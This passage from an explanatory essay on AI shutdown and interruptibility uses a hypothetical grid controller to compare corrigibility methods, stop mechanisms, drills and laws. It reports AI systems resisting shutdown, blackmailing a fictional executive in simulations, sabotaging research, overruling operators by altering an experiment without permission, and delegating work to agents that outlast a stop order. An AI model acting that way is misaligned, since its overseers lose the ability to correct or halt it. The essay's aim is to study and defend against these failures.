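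Conitzer also worries that after the valve had worked, people might restart the AI in a stronger inner sandbox, and repeat this until the valve no longer opened in time. They might also depend on an AI for years, then lose it when it found its switch. Training could interfere too, because an AI that had learned to complete every objective it received might finish the second goal before pursuing the first, perhaps by making major changes to the world.

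Conitzer presents the goal of being shut down as an addition to other safeguards. This approach has little experimental support so far. Cullen and colleagues reviewed proposals for shutdownable agents and named only three with experimental validation, and shutdown-seeking AI was not among them.

### Putting stop commands first

A designer could instead rank stop commands above every other objective. This rule is easy to state, and instructions of this kind greatly reduced resistance when models solving maths problems received a shutdown notice. But those tests used a clear command during a short task. For a system that plans ahead, the outcome depends heavily on exactly what the designer ranks first.

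Suppose the invented controller's highest objective is never to disobey a stop command. It could fully meet this objective by obeying every stop command, or by preventing any from reaching it, for example by locking the operators out.

If the controller's highest objective were instead to make sure the suspend button works, it would always have more to do, because no button is perfectly reliable. If testing the button all evening could raise its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99%, a controller that ranked its objectives strictly would have to do that and let the grid fail. It would consider the load limit only when two options made the button exactly equally reliable. Giving the button a large but finite weight would avoid this, but then a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. A controller that lost 1,000 points for ignoring a suspend command would ignore one whenever it expected to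 gain more than 1,000 by carrying on.

The ranking works best as a limit on what the system does after a command, so that once the operators press "suspend", no score can justify another cut. This limit doesn't apply in the hours before the command, when the controller might still discourage the operators from giving it.

A method by Hudson, one of the three that Cullen and colleagues say have experimental support, addresses both periods. It changes the training environment so that the system learns to act as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, but to accept a request once someone has made it. A system that plans as if requests couldn't interrupt it has no reason to prevent them, but it may also fail to prepare for them. The invented controller might begin a switching sequence that was dangerous to leave half finished, even on an evening when a suspension was likely.

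### Teaching values and reasons

The other approach is to train a model to care about what makes blackmail or sabotage wrong, and to explain its choices. Anthropic began work on this after its Claude 4 models blackmailed a fictional executive in simulations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what worked.

They traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no cases in which the model used tools as an agent. In situations this training didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had absorbed from human writing, including science fiction about hostile AI. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, adds that a scaled-down version of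 the standard safety training reduced misbehaviour in a smaller model only slightly before the improvement levelled off.

The researchers generated thousands of scenarios like those in the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples where the AI declined to use it. They then produced better examples by instructing the model that wrote them to be open about its uncertainty, avoid deception, object to rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to people. They removed these instructions before training, so Claude Sonnet 4 saw only the resulting answers, which discussed ethics more fully.

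The most efficient training data instead consisted of conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. For instance, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around someone's oversight. Claude drafted the answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have.

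The rates below are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of declining in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
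| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final rewrite of the advice, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The training lowered the rate of blackmail, measured on its own, from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories are necessary. They also found that models sometimes gave different descriptions of their own beliefs and Claude's, which suggests that the training was not fully effective.

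### Passing a known test

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios built to resemble the test, so Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good values. Kutasov and colleagues say that in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that such training can make problems harder to detect without making them much rarer.

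Their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 avoid one form of this problem, because both models had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail study. The advice conversations are also better evidence than the imitation scenarios, since they improved behaviour in tests they didn't resemble. But the researchers used those same tests to choose between training methods, so the final scores may still be somewhat inflated.

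Opus 4.5, the first released model to receive the new training, did not repeat its result of zero in every other situation. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues where an agent objects to its research team's experiment, Opus 4.5 openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 2.

That result also points to a tension in the approach, because a model with ethical views may sometimes conclude that they justify overruling its operators. Anthropic tried to prevent this in the instructions behind its better examples, which called for the model to disagree openly but defer to a human decision. Testing whether a model commits blackmail does not measure whether it will do both when it feels strongly about the outcome.

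Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would act harmfully. Their methods also wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. They mostly studied small and medium-sized models from one company, which also designed the training and ran the tests.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it assumes | What it removes | What it costs | What researchers have tested |
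|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the objective | The system wants what people want and knows how far to trust its own judgement | The reason to ignore a stop, while enough doubt remains | Delays, and good actions that people block by mistake | Mathematical models |
| A correction that makes shutdown neither better nor worse | Designers can work out what each shutdown loses | The reason to cause or prevent shutdown | The system has no reason to keep the button working | Mathematical models |
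| Preferences only between equal lengths | Training carries over to new situations | The reason to pay for a longer run | Work that depends on the system extending its own run | Small grids and small language models |
| Shutdown as the main goal | Every dangerous ability gives access to the off switch | The reason to resist shutdown | Sudden loss of the service | No capable system |
| Priority for stop commands | The ranking also covers attempts to prevent a command | The reason to carry on after a command | Possible neglect of the task | Instructions to language models during simple tasks |
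| Training in values and reasons | The lessons hold in situations unlike the training | Some willingness to harm people | Careful training data, and possible conflict with operators' decisions | Simulations with Claude models |

In *The Law of Stop*, a law article on interrupting AI systems, Perez (2026) credits engineers with real progress on the problem of systems that resist being stopped, but finds no robust solution yet. Designers could combine several approaches, for example by adding Conitzer's safety valve to a model trained in good values, but some approaches conflict. A system that treats a stop request as evidence of danger should then prefer a short run to a long one, and Thornley's training is meant to remove that kind of preference.

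## Permissions, stop mechanisms and legal duties

Training a system to accept correction can fail, and people may not find out until they need to stop it. Other precautions limit what a system can do, whatever it has learned. For example, a language model can't send an email itself. It only produces a request, which an ordinary program that holds the passwords carries out. As Perez points out in "The Law of Stop", people can therefore block the action by revoking a password or closing an account. This works only if the system can't restore its own access.

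### Limits on the controller's authority

The invented grid controller has to open district switches, but it doesn't need to edit the operators' accounts, rewrite its own software or touch the hospital's supply. If the city withholds those permissions, the controller can't lock the operators out, even if it would score better by doing so. The city could also limit it to disconnecting 2,000 homes at a time, for 30 minutes each, so that a misread instruction would black out a neighbourhood instead of the whole city. But if disconnecting 2,000 homes isn't enough on an exceptional evening, the controller has to wait for someone to raise the limit.

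A system with narrow permissions can still do permanent harm. Most households recover from a mistaken power cut once the power returns, but the man on the home ventilator may not. The city therefore has to classify cuts by whom they affect. The invented controller might need an operator's approval before disconnecting any address on a medical register, and if nobody answered, it would have to choose other homes. This gives an operator the chance to catch a mistake before it does permanent harm, but it doesn't protect patients who are missing from the register.

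Permission usually lasts until somebody withdraws it. Some researchers propose computer chips that reverse this default and stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. The invented city could similarly give its controller a permit that expires at 3 a.m. each day, when demand is low, and use switches that reject any command without a valid permit. If the operators pressed "suspend" and nothing happened, they could leave the permit unrenewed, and the controller could make no new cuts after 3 a.m.

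A permit that expires gives the controller less to gain from blocking a stop command and more from securing a renewal. An operator who renews the permit every night out of habit also removes much of the protection. Eurasia Review would require current evidence for each renewal, and that evidence has to come from a source other than the controller.

### Stopping everything the system has started

In a hypothetical case in the same article, a military officer suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but the system had delegated some of the work to a second agent, which keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The invented controller could cause the same problem if it had written a month of cuts into timers in the district switches.

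Perez identifies at least six places where people can halt an agent. The table shows what these would be for the invented controller if its model ran on another company's servers.

| Where people intervene | Who usually controls it | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Switching commands already sent |
| The link to the district switches | The city | Attempts by another route, such as a contractor's system |
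| The server running the control program | The city or a cloud company | A copy of the program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's developer | The control program, with commands still pending |
| The processors | In principle, a chip maker or regulator | Timers in the district switches |
| The equipment's electricity supply | A utility or data centre | The same timers, and the power cut may destroy records |

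No single intervention stops every process, and none undoes what has already happened, such as a message that sent the steelworkers home. The city needs a list of every process the controller can start and a way to cancel each one. It could also make the timers check for a valid permit before each cut, so that the cuts stop when the controller's authority ends.

The order of steps in a shutdown can matter as much as how much of the system it stops. Trained operators at chemical plants follow a written sequence because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. If the operators of the invented grid suspended the controller and reconnected every home at once, the sudden load might bring the grid down, so they need a procedure for reconnecting the homes in stages.

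The system must also check who is giving a stop command, because an attacker who can imitate one could use it to black out a city. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Finally, the invented city must be able to run without the controller. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. The city would need manual controls, staff who have practised with them, and a plan that supplies the hospital and water pumps first. Without these, operators may be afraid to stop the controller, even if the stop button works perfectly.

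### Why people don't press the button

On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The button worked, and anyone was allowed to use it. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but the first shows that bystanders may not press a working stop button even in an emergency.

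Professionals hesitate too. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such cases.

With AI systems, the person who sees the danger may have no authority to act. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. California faced a similar problem after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. The state's refinery rules now guarantee that any employee can recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and that the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. The invented city could give the same right to a line worker who sees a district lose power for no reason.

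An operator may also have the authority to stop a system but no way of knowing whether it has stopped. Her screen may display "suspended" while the timers keep running, so she needs readings from the independent meters on the district cables.

### Testing the stop with a drill

An organisation can find these weaknesses by stopping the system on purpose. On a mild night, an assessor in the invented city could let the controller start its usual work, including its timers, and then feed it a false load reading without warning the operators. The operators would have to notice the problem, decide what to do, stop the controller and confirm on the cable meters that every cut had ended. They would then run the grid by hand for two hours before restoring the controller.

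The assessor should time the whole response. If the operators took 3 minutes to notice the fault, 4 to decide, 1 to send the command and 4 to confirm it, they needed 12 minutes. That is too slow for a fault that does serious damage after 10, even though sending the command took only 1. An assessor who looks only at the average can miss such failures. Nine drills of 6 minutes and one of 40 average 9.4 minutes, which is within the 10-minute limit, but in the 40-minute drill the city would have suffered the damage.

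Other drills could have an operator withdraw permission halfway through a switching sequence, or an outsider send a false stop command. Eurasia Review recommends reassessing a system whenever it gets a new model, tool or permission, and distinguishes three findings:

- If the system went beyond its authority, it violated a boundary.
- If people couldn't contain it in time, operational control failed.
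- If the records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified.

An organisation is likely to treat missing records as good news because they contain no evidence of harm. The article argues that the organisation should have to show that it can still enforce the system's limits, and to reduce the system's permissions until it has done so. This is reasonable for a system that runs a power grid but too strict for one that sorts holiday photographs.

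A controller might behave well in a drill and badly in a real emergency. This is a smaller problem for drills than for tests of the controller's values, because drills mainly test the people, switches and procedures around the controller.

### The proposed duty of interruptibility

Perez argues that the law should require organisations to keep a working stop mechanism. He had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in cases involving deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, and the technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots or agents.

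The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems, because a database of harms will miss many systems that someone stopped in time. The finding about what was missing is more useful because it suggests that a legal duty to build in a stop mechanism would help most with machines and agents.

Existing law rarely imposes a stop requirement. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law doesn't settle which agency should act.

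His proposal has several parts:

- Whoever controls one of the places where people can halt an agent must maintain the ability to do so, under a plan agreed before the agent goes into use.
- In an emergency, a public agency may order cloud companies and similar firms to interrupt a specified activity.
- Each order must give reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency shows that it is still necessary, and state the conditions for restarting. The affected companies can have it reviewed promptly.
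- Regulators and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends.

The limits on emergency orders are a response to a case that began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, but Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known. The company restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The order was an export-control measure, and no AI law specified what evidence it needed or when it should end.

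The proposal also has limits. An agency can order only companies in its jurisdiction, while an agent may depend on firms in several countries. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security companies and internet registries had to rely on voluntary cooperation to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The agency would also need technical staff who could judge the evidence quickly. A mistaken order could disrupt a hospital or a power grid.

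### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union already requires a stop mechanism in certain AI systems, though the duty doesn't apply yet. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
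- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements cover information, understanding and the ability to stop the system. Article 26 covers authority, requiring the deployer (the organisation using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 14 doesn't mention how much time an overseer needs. Perez adds that the Act never defines a safe state and gives no public authority the power to use the stop button.

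*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It may be a regulated product that needs outside assessment, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one. Or it may have a use on a list of sensitive ones, which includes safety components in the electricity supply.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies as reasons. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the postponement the most consequential amendment.

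The invented controller would probably be high-risk, but not in every version. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to draft guidelines, excludes systems that only forecast demand or recommend actions. The amended Act also excludes systems used only for efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exclusion doesn't seem to cover a controller that can cut off a ventilator. The line is less clear for software that detects anomalies in grid data. The Commission includes one such system because it supports decisions about load and shutdowns, but excludes another because a human operator checks its findings. A nominal human check might therefore help a company avoid the rules on human oversight.

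Timing creates a larger gap. If a private utility installed the hypothetical controller before December 2027, Article 14 would apply only if its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### American laws and company commitments

US states have mostly passed laws that require reporting. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt a model. According to Perez, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent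 risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

From January 2027, a 2026 Colorado law gives people the right to request human review of adverse decisions, "to the extent commercially reasonable". A review may reverse a loan refusal, but the system that made the decision keeps running. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not passed, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to intervene after certain incidents.

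Company policies leave the same gap. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is already running. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 recommends internal controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system. Companies can stop their own models, as Anthropic did in June, but in these documents they haven't promised to keep that ability in working order or said when they would use it.

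### Objections and replies

People who have to approve too much stop reading what they approve. If the invented controller made 300 switching decisions an evening and each took two minutes to check, an operator would need ten hours to check them all. If she checked only cuts that affected addresses on the medical register, and there were five of them, she would need ten minutes. Approval is therefore useful only if the city lets the controller make most decisions without it and relies on narrow permissions to limit the harm from its mistakes.

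A business article on Mondaq objects more broadly that keeping a human in the loop and a kill switch is "now impossible in the very scenarios that need it most", because the most complex agents act too quickly and opaquely for people to follow. This is convincing about approving each action, but less so about stopping the agent, since an operator can withdraw a controller's access to the switches without understanding its reasoning. The operator does need to know when to withdraw access and what will happen next. Where nobody can work that out, the article is right that organisations should use such agents only with a compelling reason and a very experienced team.

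Precautions also slow systems down. The switching that protects a transformer has to happen within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve, so the engineers have to set its limits beforehand, in equipment that the controller can't alter. Sometimes those limits will block an action that would have helped. The city can reduce how often this happens by widening the limits after successful drills, but can't eliminate it.

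The electricity industry association Eurelectric warned that a broad definition of "safety component" would increase compliance work without adding safety. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Both criticisms are fair if a company can comply just by naming an overseer and putting a stop button on a screen. A regulator could ask for the results of the latest shutdown drill, including the slowest response time and any processes that kept running, although Article 14 doesn't require companies to record them.

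The hardest problem is a competitor that takes no precautions. In the invented city, the steelworks threatened to leave for a place with cheaper, unsupervised electricity. A common rule removes this advantage among the companies it covers, and the AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell in the European Union. But the Act exempts military systems, and its treatment of older systems could favour a utility that installs its controller early. Some precautions are worth having even if competitors refuse them. A tested stop mechanism would have cost Knight Capital little, and without one its staff had to improvise while losses mounted. Manual crews are harder to justify to shareholders, because the company pays for them every year while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise lose electricity.
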